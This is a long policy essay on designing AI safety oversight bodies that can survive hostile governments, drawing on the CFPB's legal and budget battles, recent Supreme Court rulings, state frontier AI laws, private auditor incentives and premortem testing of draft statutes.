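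The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was protected against dismissal for ten years. A California law firm that offered debt relief refused the bureau's demand for documents and argued that the director's job security was unconstitutional. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed by 5 to 4. It held that a single person with so much executive power had to answer to the president. But the statute contained a severability clause, which tells judges to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part, and the bureau survived. Drafters of other laws can easily include the same clause.

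Presidents of both parties have used the ruling. On his first day in office, Joe Biden obtained the resignation of Trump's director, and Trump fired Biden's director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025. Under the original statute, Trump would have needed to show good cause to remove Chopra before October 2026.

### The bureau's money

A group representing payday lenders challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, arguing that it violated the constitutional rule that no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge 7 to 2 in May 2024. It held that an appropriation is simply a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes it can be spent on, and that Congress need not pass a new one every year.

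Fourteen months later, Congress lowered the cap from 12% to 6.5%, reducing the most the bureau could draw from roughly $823 million a year to $446 million. Republicans made the change in a budget reconciliation bill. They had first tried to lower the cap to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian objected.

This exposed a weakness in standing funds. Abolishing the bureau would take 60 votes in the Senate, but 51 can change its funding formula because that is a budget measure. Standing funds therefore protect a body when Congress is deadlocked, but not when both chambers have hostile majorities, which is when Lewis found agencies at greatest risk. A reserve holding several years' money would help, although Congress could take that back in a reconciliation bill too.

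The formula also depended on the director asking for the money. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, became acting head of the bureau in February 2025 and soon told the Federal Reserve that he needed nothing for the next quarter. That November, government lawyers argued that there was no money to ask for. The statute lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which they took to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve was running at a loss.

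Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) reports that three federal district courts have rejected this reading. In the third case, brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia, an Oregon judge held in September 2026 that Vought's refusal to request funding violated both the law on agency procedure and the separation of powers. A law creating an AI body could prevent most of this dispute with one sentence requiring the Treasury to transfer a stated sum each quarter, whether or not the body's head asks for it.

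### The attempt to shrink it

Vought also planned to cut the staff by 90%. The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson temporarily barred mass dismissals. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court* (2026), she thought the union was likely to show that the executive can't effectively eliminate an agency that Congress has ordered to exist and perform specific tasks. The statute's list of duties therefore gave the agency some protection that the limit on dismissing the director no longer could.

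A year later the administration proposed a milder plan that would have kept 556 of the remaining 1,174 employees, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). An appeals court refused in June 2026 to let the layoffs begin and returned the case to Judge Jackson. In July she agreed to pause her review because both sides wanted Trump's nominee for director to look at the plan first if the Senate confirmed him (Jarvis, *Judge OKs Pause On Reviewing CFPB Layoff Plan*, 2026).

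The administration had other ways to reduce the staff. It cut benefits, closed the regional offices, and announced in May that everyone would have to work in Washington. Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, described the relocation as likely to make people resign. It is now on hold too. But a ban on mass layoffs doesn't stop people from leaving an agency where they have little to do, and by July 2026 almost 40% of the January 2025 staff had retired or left voluntarily.

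Although the Senate must confirm the bureau's director, the administration ran the bureau through acting directors. Federal law limits how long an acting head may serve, and Vought reached the limit on August 1, 2026. His deputy, Mark Paoletta, who was also general counsel at Vought's budget office, then took over as acting director. Mondaq's *Deputy Director Paoletta Assumes CFPB Acting Director Role* (2026) advised companies to expect no change in priorities. In September, a Senate committee approved the nominee, Brian Johnson, 13 to 11. Democrats objected that Johnson, an executive at the bank Capital One and a former deputy director of the bureau, was too close to the industry, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). In early December, the relocation plan was still awaiting review by a confirmed director.

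A drafter could name a senior career official as the automatic acting head. The CFPB's statute had a similar rule, under which the deputy director would serve when the director was absent. When Cordray, the director, left in 2017, he promoted an ally to deputy so that she would succeed him. Trump instead appointed Mick Mulvaney under the general law on vacancies, and a judge let the appointment stand. To prevent this, a succession clause would have to state that it applies instead of the general law.

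### The bureau in late 2026

*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report published by the congressional auditor GAO on December 1, 2026, describes an agency that is open but does much less. Under its new priorities, the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It started one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 in earlier years. According to Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026), that case was against Synapse, a financial technology company that had failed to account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits, and the bureau fined it $1.

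The bureau told the GAO that it made the change to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its statutory authority. In its report to Congress, summarised in National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau’s Regulatory* (2026), the bureau says it now prefers cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses. A new administration may reasonably choose different cases from its predecessor, but a market as large as American consumer finance probably produced more than one case worth starting.

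| Protection | Attack | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute that created the bureau** | Attempt to shut it without Congress | Held, since the bureau still exists |
| **Duties that courts can enforce** | Plans to dismiss 90% and later about half of the staff | Delayed the damage: no mass layoffs, but almost 40% of staff left |
| **Limit on dismissing the director** | Lawsuit, then dismissal | Failed |
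| **Money from the Federal Reserve** | Lawsuit, refusal to ask for money, lower cap | Held in court so far, but Congress cut the cap by 46% |
| **Senate confirmation of the director** | Acting directors since February 2025 | Failed to give the bureau independent leadership |

The delay left more staff for any later director who wanted to revive the bureau. The bureau had 1,748 employees in January 2025, and a 90% cut would have left about 175. In July 2026 it still had 1,069.

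Courts could protect the CFPB's staff more easily than its work. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case, because every agency has to choose among cases. The CFPB was therefore most vulnerable where its statute left a task to the director's judgment. An AI safety body's statute could require it to test every model above a certain threshold and publish a summary. A court could then order the body to do so, but no statute could make a hostile head run the tests well.

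A body that loses staff can also become a danger to the people it protects. An inspector general rated the CFPB's information security 2 out of 5 and partly blamed staff departures, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. The bureau's chief information officer said the report lacked context and pointed out that there had been no major breach that year. An AI safety body might hold details of how to get past a model's safeguards, so its founders should require it to return or destroy those details if it can no longer keep them secure.

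### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

*Seila Law* did not apply to boards, so for a few years a designer could still hope to protect a body by having five people lead it instead of one. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court removed that protection for most federal regulators. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming any of the causes that the statute required. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court held by 6 to 3 that he could do so, and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

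The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, the president must be able to dismiss the leaders of an agency that exercises executive power. An agency does so when it writes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them for the government. The ruling would clearly cover a Frontier Inspection Board that fined developers. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which no AI body could claim.

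Congress can protect an evaluator from the president more easily than it can protect a regulator. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the Supreme Court majority as writing that Congress may still create "independent agencies to assist it with its functions". Congress could place a testing laboratory in its own branch, alongside the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be fired by the president. The laboratory could test models by agreement and publish the results, but it could not fine anyone or write binding rules. It would also need money from Congress every year unless the law provided otherwise. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which was in the same position.

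For a regulator, the Congressional Research Service suggests procedural limits, such as a quorum or a rule that major decisions need more than a simple majority. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would require at least one minority vote. These limits can stop a captured board from weakening a rule, but they can't make a board act. A president can also now break a quorum by firing members. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

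The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect officials below an agency's head. A drafter could therefore give the job of certifying test results to a career scientist whom only the agency's head may dismiss, and only for misconduct. This might not survive a lawsuit, but trying it carries little risk if the statute has a severability clause. A state has more freedom because the ruling concerns the federal president. California's constitution, for example, lets the legislature remove a utilities commissioner only for reasons such as neglect or corruption, and only by a two-thirds vote. Congress could still preempt the rules of a state body protected in this way.

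### Unclear powers, fines and private bodies

*Loper Bright* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, is easier to draft around because the Court accepted that Congress may explicitly let an agency define a term. If a statute regulates "dangerous models" without defining them, a judge will decide what is dangerous. If it regulates "models that meet criteria the Board sets by rule, considering computing power, test results and access to tools", the judge should ask only whether the Board stayed within that instruction and had good reasons. Judges also still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, so a statute can tie the Board's powers to factual questions, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

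A statute should spell out a safety body's most drastic powers. After *West Virginia v. EPA*, a body that wanted to halt the release of a major model could not rely on a general duty to "ensure safety". Its statute should say that it may halt a release, and under what conditions. Sponsors will find this uncomfortable, because opponents can easily attack an explicit power to stop products in their advertisements.

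In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted agencies' power to impose fines without a jury. The SEC had used an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Court held that he had a right to a jury because the claim closely resembled a kind of lawsuit that juries had always heard. A case against a developer for lying in its safety plan would look much the same. A fine for filing the plan late doesn't clearly resemble any such lawsuit and might be allowed, but this is uncertain.

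A drafter can avoid the problem by having the Board seek its fines in federal court. The Board could still use its own procedures for orders that aren't fines, such as a demand for documents or the withdrawal of an auditor's license. Court cases are slower and more expensive, and a company with good lawyers can stretch one out for years. The Board should also be able to bring cases with its own lawyers. Otherwise the Justice Department, led by an attorney general who answers to the president, could quietly decline to file them.

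Private bodies face a different limit, which matters for the plans to copy FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, through an expedited procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington held by 2 to 1 that FINRA could not do so until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that expulsion would put Alpine out of business before any public official reviewed its case, and that the Constitution probably doesn't let a private organisation use that much government power without supervision. The judges did not object to FINRA's existence, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

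An industry body that could ban a developer's models from the market would have the same problem. Its founders could give a public agency perhaps five days to approve or reject a ban before it takes effect, and let the agency issue a short emergency order in the meantime. The agency would then need enough of its own experts to judge a frontier model in five days, which reduces one of the main attractions of self-regulation. California's licensed auditors are probably safer from this sort of challenge, because they report their findings and leave penalties to public officials.

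AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* suggests that, as protection against dismissal weakens, Congress should rely more on precise statutes, disclosure and rules that nobody can change before a set date. For example, a statute could fix the testing requirements for three years so that a new head could not relax them. However, the statute would also stop the new head from tightening them, and AI can change a lot in three years.

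### When the protected body is wrong

Insulation sometimes keeps elected politicians from getting something they are right to want. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that the president must be able to remove officials who use his power, so that voters can hold him responsible for what those officials do. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* discusses an earlier case in which the Court warned that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". If a protected AI board approved a model that then caused a disaster, the president could say he had no control over the board, and its members would never face an election.

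Lewis has a related worry that if protected agencies survive and the others don't, each president will inherit a government that is harder to manage than his predecessor's.

The Interstate Commerce Commission shows how protecting a regulator from politics can go wrong. Congress created it in 1887 to restrain the railways. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted the commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate river shipping too. Lewis quotes him as saying that "Transportation should be no political football". The commission stayed fairly free of presidential influence, but it spent decades limiting competition in trucking, to the benefit of established firms. Congress largely stopped this in 1980 and closed the commission in 1995.

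An AI safety body could become obsolete much faster. It might still be testing chatbots when most of the danger came from agents, and its protected head might be the person who designed the tests. Protections against capture also make it harder to fix an agency that has already been captured. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) raised this problem in reply to Barkow and proposed an office in the executive branch that would investigate agencies for capture. The executive would have to carry out the office's recommendations unless Congress formally objected. Reforms could then go ahead without Congress having to act, but a president who disliked a strict regulator could have the office call it captured.

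The objection is strongest for decisions that trade one public good against another, such as how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. Voters have a claim to control those decisions, but no similar claim to decide whether a model passed a test. A designer could therefore protect the measurements and their publication as firmly as the law allows, and let an official whom the president can fire decide whether to block a model. If the president then overruled the testers, the public would still know the test results.

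A review date is another reply, but its effect depends on what happens if legislators do nothing. In Texas, many state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a bill that would have kept the state's medical board open, to force a special session on unrelated bills. An AI body with an expiry date would give its opponents the same opportunity. A safer design would require an outside review every four or five years and guarantee a vote in both chambers on the reviewers' recommendations, but let the body continue if the vote failed. Legislators could still change a body that had gone wrong, but they would have to vote for the change.

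Congress can also override individual decisions. It can't give that power to one chamber or a committee, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that an override must pass both chambers and then go to the president, like any other law. The existing procedure for cancelling new rules meets this condition. Congress used it in 2025 to cancel a CFPB rule, and Trump signed the repeal. The rule would have made many large banks cap their overdraft fees at $5 or justify higher ones, and the bureau expected it to save customers up to $5 billion a year.

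The rule's supporters lost, but on a specific question in a recorded vote, and the bureau kept its other powers. That is a much better way to settle a disagreement than emptying the agency. The procedure needs one change for an AI body. If Congress cancels an agency's rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" without a new law, so one badly drafted testing rule could block further rules on the subject for years. The body's statute could let it issue a corrected version after twelve months.

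## Building supporters and backup, and testing a draft against its opponents

Congress can repeal any legal protection it gives a safety body, so the body also needs supporters who would make repeal politically risky. Its work is safer still if someone else can continue it after a defeat. Sponsors can plan for both while the law is still a draft.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that a reform tends to last when it gives groups a stake in keeping it, leads companies or citizens to make investments they can't easily reverse, and divides its opponents. Later politicians may then keep a law they would not have passed themselves.

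Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes an airline could fly and what it could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act removed these controls in stages and closed the board at the end of 1984. By then airlines had spent heavily on reorganising their routes around large hub airports, new airlines had started, and some older ones had gone bankrupt. The survivors had built their businesses on the new rules, and anyone who wanted the old rules back no longer had an agency to lobby. Mystal (2025), in *Who Gave Away the Skies to the Airlines?*, blames the reform for "truly miserable air travel", which could be true even though the reform lasted.

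The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 lasted less than 18 months. It protected older Americans from very large medical bills, and both parties had voted for it by wide margins. But Congress made older people pay for the new benefits themselves, partly through an extra income tax of up to $800 per person in the first year. The main drug benefit was not due to start until 1991, and many of those who would pay the most already had similar insurance from a former employer. They protested, and Congress repealed nearly all of the act in 1989.

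New programs are often fragile. In a Niskanen Center podcast, Patashnik cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal program has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At 4.5% a year, about 37% of programs would change substantially or end within the decade. Patashnik also cites evidence that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that passed with the votes of only one party.

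He thinks some of the trouble is predictable, especially when a law spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large early losses on a few organised groups, as regulation of frontier developers would. He also sees a problem with public health rules, which may prevent many illnesses without anyone knowing that they would have fallen ill. An AI safety body has the same problem.

A popular program doesn't always have the political effects its sponsors wanted. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that Medicare built strong support for itself but did not lead to similar coverage for other groups, which some of its sponsors had hoped for. Galvin and Thurston (2020), in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*, question the common belief that people reward a party for passing a law that helps them. An AI safety body therefore can't rely on gratitude for support and needs to provide something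 that people use regularly and would miss.

### Services that could create defenders

Companies that buy AI systems are probably the best potential supporters, because every congressional district has some and they can use the test results. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* already advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. A safety body could publish a standard rating that hospitals and banks could write into those contracts. Suppose 4,000 companies each spend $50,000 on purchasing rules that depend on the rating. They would then have a $200 million stake in the body's survival, because closing it would force them to do the work again.

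If an insurer covers 2,000 businesses that all use the same AI model, one fault could produce 2,000 claims at once. The insurer would want to know which models its customers use and how each one fails, but it can't easily find out alone. In 1894, fire insurers in Chicago backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because faulty electrical equipment was causing fires they had to pay for. AI insurers could also pay for safety testing, but they could instead exclude AI from their policies, which would leave them no reason to defend the tests.

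Security agencies would be powerful defenders of a civilian body, since both parties listen to them. The body could give them early warning of a model that is unusually good at hacking. But they might prefer to take over the work. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the administration considered having the National Security Agency and two other security offices oversee model reviews. A civilian body is safer from a takeover if it also does something these agencies don't want to do, such as publishing ratings for hospitals.

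Developers that already comply have a reason to make their rivals comply too. Their support can also divide the opposition, as Patashnik's theory recommends. Illinois kept a requirement for outside audits in its 2026 AI safety law despite fierce lobbying by the technology industry, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). But a developer may defend only the version of oversight it prefers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes Anthropic's draft bill, under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. The draft would also override some state laws and bar every other federal department from suspending such a model.

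The public is the largest group and the hardest to organise. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and standards set by government. These groups could raise the alarm if a president attacked the body. People would have more reason to care about the body if they used its work, for example by checking a chatbot's rating before letting a child use the chatbot, as they check crash ratings before buying a car.

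A body that offers these services and depends on banks for political support may gradually assign its best people to the banks' questions. A bank mostly wants to know whether a model leaks data or makes mistakes with money, and it has little use for a test of whether the model can help someone make a virus. The body's founders could reserve a fixed share of the budget for catastrophic risks, but the services would then be smaller and win less political support.

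### Modest powers first, or full powers at once

Opponents have less to fear from a body with modest powers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, welcomed a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell partly because it would rely on NIST, whose standards are normally voluntary. A new body that starts with modest powers could use a quiet first few years to hire people, improve its tests and find users.

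An institution that starts with modest powers as a temporary step may never gain stronger ones. The American institute, now called CAISI, began in 2023 with voluntary agreements. A bill from August 2026 would have it track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own and let it ask developers for internal figures. The bill followed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, but one of its two sponsors stressed that taking part would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

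Sponsors who ask for full powers hope to use the attention that follows an incident. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it risked opposition from states, consumer groups and developers. Attention also fades, and by early December Congress had passed none of these bills.

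Suppose a modest bill to create an AI safety body has a 70% chance of passing, and a later law to strengthen that body would then have a 30% chance. The modest route has a 21% chance of producing a strong body and a 49% chance of leaving a weak one. If a bill granting full powers from the start has a 25% chance of passing, it is slightly more likely to produce a strong body but has a 75% chance of producing nothing. On these invented figures, the modest route is better if a weak body is worth at least about 8% as much as a strong one. That threshold is low, but a weak body could fall below it if its existence convinced legislators that they had dealt with the problem.

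Sponsors can also improve the odds of the second step by putting it in the first law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried a version of this in 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that their bill would have started with a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department, which would also have helped outside organisations evaluate models. The department would then have used the results to propose a permanent system. The bill's text on congress.wiki requires that proposal to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test data. Congress would still have had to vote on the proposal, so opponents would have had a second chance to stop it. If the law instead sets a date for the stronger powers to begin, opponents need enough votes to change the date, although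 Europe's experience shows that they may get them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it passed, delays in setting up the agency would hurt the industry, so developers would have an urgent reason to want it open, funded and staffed. But the bill would also stop work at every leading laboratory, which would likely unite companies that now disagree about regulation. It is therefore most useful for making a milder bill look attractive.

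After an incident, sponsors should probably ask first for the powers that will be hardest to get later, above all compulsory access to models. They can leave licensing until the tests are good enough to support it. A body with compulsory access would provoke more resistance than a voluntary one, but it could use that access to improve its tests, and without access it may never be ready for stronger powers.

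### Backup in the states

If a federal body fails, state bodies may still do part of its job. Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law, and the first to require outside audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), so if one office ignores a report, the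 other still has it.

The Illinois audits check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with an undemanding plan can pass easily. Illinois still requires more than New York, which dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 complement the Illinois law. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor of their choice. California doesn't require an audit, but it registers auditors and licenses some as IVOs, so a developer could meet its Illinois duty with an auditor that California has checked. The Illinois duty would continue even if California's agency stopped issuing licenses, and California would still have its register if Illinois repealed its law.

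Governor Newsom then tried to speed up the California laws. According to Mondaq, an executive order he signed on September 18 moved some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies. But term limits force him to leave office in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. His successor can withdraw the order with a signature, which would leave the two statutes in place with their original, later deadlines.

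Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws together as "essentially a national framework". Three separate laws are quite good protection against a state governor or legislature, but much weaker protection against Congress. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the June 2026 federal draft could preempt all three.

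Suppose, for illustration, that two bodies each have a 60% chance of surviving for ten years. If their fates are independent, the chance that both fail is 40% of 40%, or 16%, so the chance that at least one survives is 84%. If a single government can close both and would always treat them alike, that chance is only 60%, the same as with one body.

Real bodies are usually somewhere in between. Suppose Congress has a 20% chance of preempting both, and each otherwise has a 75% chance of surviving its own state's politics. Each body still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that at least one survives is now 75%. Adding a third state would raise it to only 79%. If there were no risk of preemption and each body still had a 60% chance, adding a third would raise the chance that at least one survives from 84% to 94%. A supporter with limited time may therefore do more good by fighting preemption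 than by persuading another state to copy the same law.

Backup also costs money, because developers have to deal with every body that survives. State rules can clash, too. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, notes in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. The frontier laws have avoided such conflicts so far by using nearly the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). States can keep costs down by accepting each other's reports and audits, but then a bad audit in one state affects all of them.

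### The SAFE AI Act outline

A federal law can also add a body without removing the state ones. On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, provide for civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt protections stronger than the federal ones.

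The sponsors asked for some of the strongest powers immediately, while trying to limit resistance. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, where the White House had opposed a state AI bill that year, emphasised that the law would leave room for her state's own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice from experts and working with the committees that would handle the bill. This lets possible rivals help write it, but also lets opponents see it early. One Republican sponsor offers little protection against a later Republican majority, though it is better than none if Patashnik is right about laws that pass with one party's votes.

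Senator Mark Warner has a different bill with the same short name, which his office presents as a measure against AI-generated sexual abuse images (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). His main proposal for frontier models is the Secure AI Development Act. It would require government testing before deployment but keep incident reports voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

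### Private regulators and the lenient auditor

Private auditors are another kind of backup, because a company that audits AI in several countries can survive a change of government in one of them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes giving such companies a much larger role than California does. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield first published the idea in 2019.

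Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators compete to find ways of achieving it, and the government licenses them and checks their results. Every company the law covers must buy the services of one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark think that legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI, and that industry standards leave moral and political choices to people nobody elected. Their plan therefore leaves those choices to the government and the technical work to the market.

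Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, in which case competition would reward leniency instead of better inspection. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for another four years. A harsh report would put $20 million at risk. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid payments that depend on an evaluation's outcome, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year.

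Good evidence from outside AI supports this worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private pollution auditors. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

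In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private AI regulators. Careful inspection costs more in their model, so a careful regulator loses one unit per company before any government payment, while a careless one breaks even. AI companies see how careful their regulator is before deciding whether to take safety seriously.

If the government pays every regulator three units per company, a careful regulator keeps two after spending one on inspection, while a careless one keeps all three, so carelessness still pays better. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. If careful inspection frightens companies into behaving safely, the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the unit it spent on inspection.

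Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays a regulator unless the regulator missed unsafe behavior it should have found. With the same three units, a careful regulator whose companies behave safely keeps two. A careless regulator keeps all three only when the government fails to notice what the regulator missed. If the government notices half the failures, the careless regulator averages 1.5 units and would do better to be careful. If the government notices only a quarter, the careless regulator averages 2.25, so carelessness is again more profitable.

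The scheme therefore needs a public body that can find the failures, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. If a hostile government closes that body, the private regulators may stay open but lose their reason to be strict, which would make them a poor backup. The model may also underestimate how lenient regulators would be, because it assigns companies to regulators instead of letting them choose.

California's rules deal with part of the problem. According to Mondaq, an auditor can't assign anyone who had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. It must also keep its reports for at least ten years, so if a model later causes harm, investigators can check what the auditor knew. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes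 a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. If that organisation also assigned them, as the researchers did in Gujarat, developers could no longer shop for leniency. They also couldn't refuse an auditor who was incompetent or had a conflict of interest, so they would need a way to object for stated reasons.

### Testing a draft

Sponsors usually test a draft by asking whether it would work if everyone did their job. They should also ask how it would fail. The psychologist Gary Klein described a way to do this in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then the team reads them out and revises the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan find it easier to explain an imagined failure. In a 2010 experiment,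 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that premortems reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. This shows that the method can make planners less complacent, but not that their revised plans succeed more often.

The next step is to work out whose agreement matters. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more people with different preferences have to agree. Adding a veto player who wants the same thing as an existing one makes no difference. A body gains nothing, for example, if its director needs permission from the minister who appointed him, because the two will usually agree.

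Suppose Congress is considering a National Model Laboratory, which would test frontier models but not regulate them. The draft puts it in the Commerce Department and funds it with $80 million in annual appropriations. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the director. Developers provide models by agreement, and the director publishes results "when appropriate".

| Veto point | Who could gain from blocking it | How they could do it |
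|---|---|---|
| **House or Senate committee** | A chair whose own committee would lose influence | Never schedule the bill |
| **Senate vote** | Developers that expect bad results | Persuade 41 senators |
| **Annual appropriation** | Legislators who want the money for something else | Keep the budget flat as the work grows |
| **Choice of director** | A president who wants no embarrassing reports | Leave the post empty or appoint an opponent |
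| **Access to a model** | A developer with a dangerous new product | Negotiate until after the release |
| **Publication** | The host department, a rival agency or the developer | Decide that publication isn't "appropriate" |

Suppose a hostile president takes office in January 2029. Repealing the law would require 60 votes in the Senate, and cutting the budget would require a majority and a public argument. Leaving the director's post empty would be easier, but staff could still publish under an acting head. The easiest attack would be to tell a cooperative director to stop publishing, which would take one phone call and wouldn't require anyone to break the law or announce a decision. CAISI's public reports stopped in much the same way in 2026.

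The sponsors could replace "when appropriate" with a duty to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing each evaluation. The director could withhold details that would help an attacker, but would have to explain each omission to the GAO, which doesn't answer to the president and can tell Congress if the director abuses the exception. Asking the Secretary to approve omissions instead would be useless, for the reason Tsebelis gives.

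This change would make some developers less willing to cooperate. Suppose the original draft would lead to 40 published evaluations over four years under a friendly government and none under a hostile one. If there is a 40% chance of a hostile government, the expected total is 24. With the 60-day rule, a hostile government would still have to publish 25 if all five developers kept cooperating. If one withdrew in protest, the totals would fall to 32 under a friendly government and 20 under a hostile one. The expected total would then be about 27, so the change would still be worth making. If two withdrew, the expected total would be only about 20, and the sponsors should keep the old wording or find a better rule.

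They should then run the test again, because a hostile director has an easy reply to the 60-day rule. He can avoid finishing any evaluations. The sponsors can record each change they considered, including those they rejected:

| Change | Attack it makes harder | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish within 60 days** | Quietly withholding results | Developers may withdraw, and attackers may learn something | Adopt if no more than one developer is likely to leave |
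| **Give copies of the tests to two state agencies** | Closing the laboratory or losing its methods | More people could leak the tests, and developers could then train models to pass them | Adopt for tests that aren't secret |
| **Require a test of every frontier model before release** | Leaving evaluations unfinished, or withholding a model | More senators may oppose the bill, and releases may be slower | Leave out unless the votes are available |

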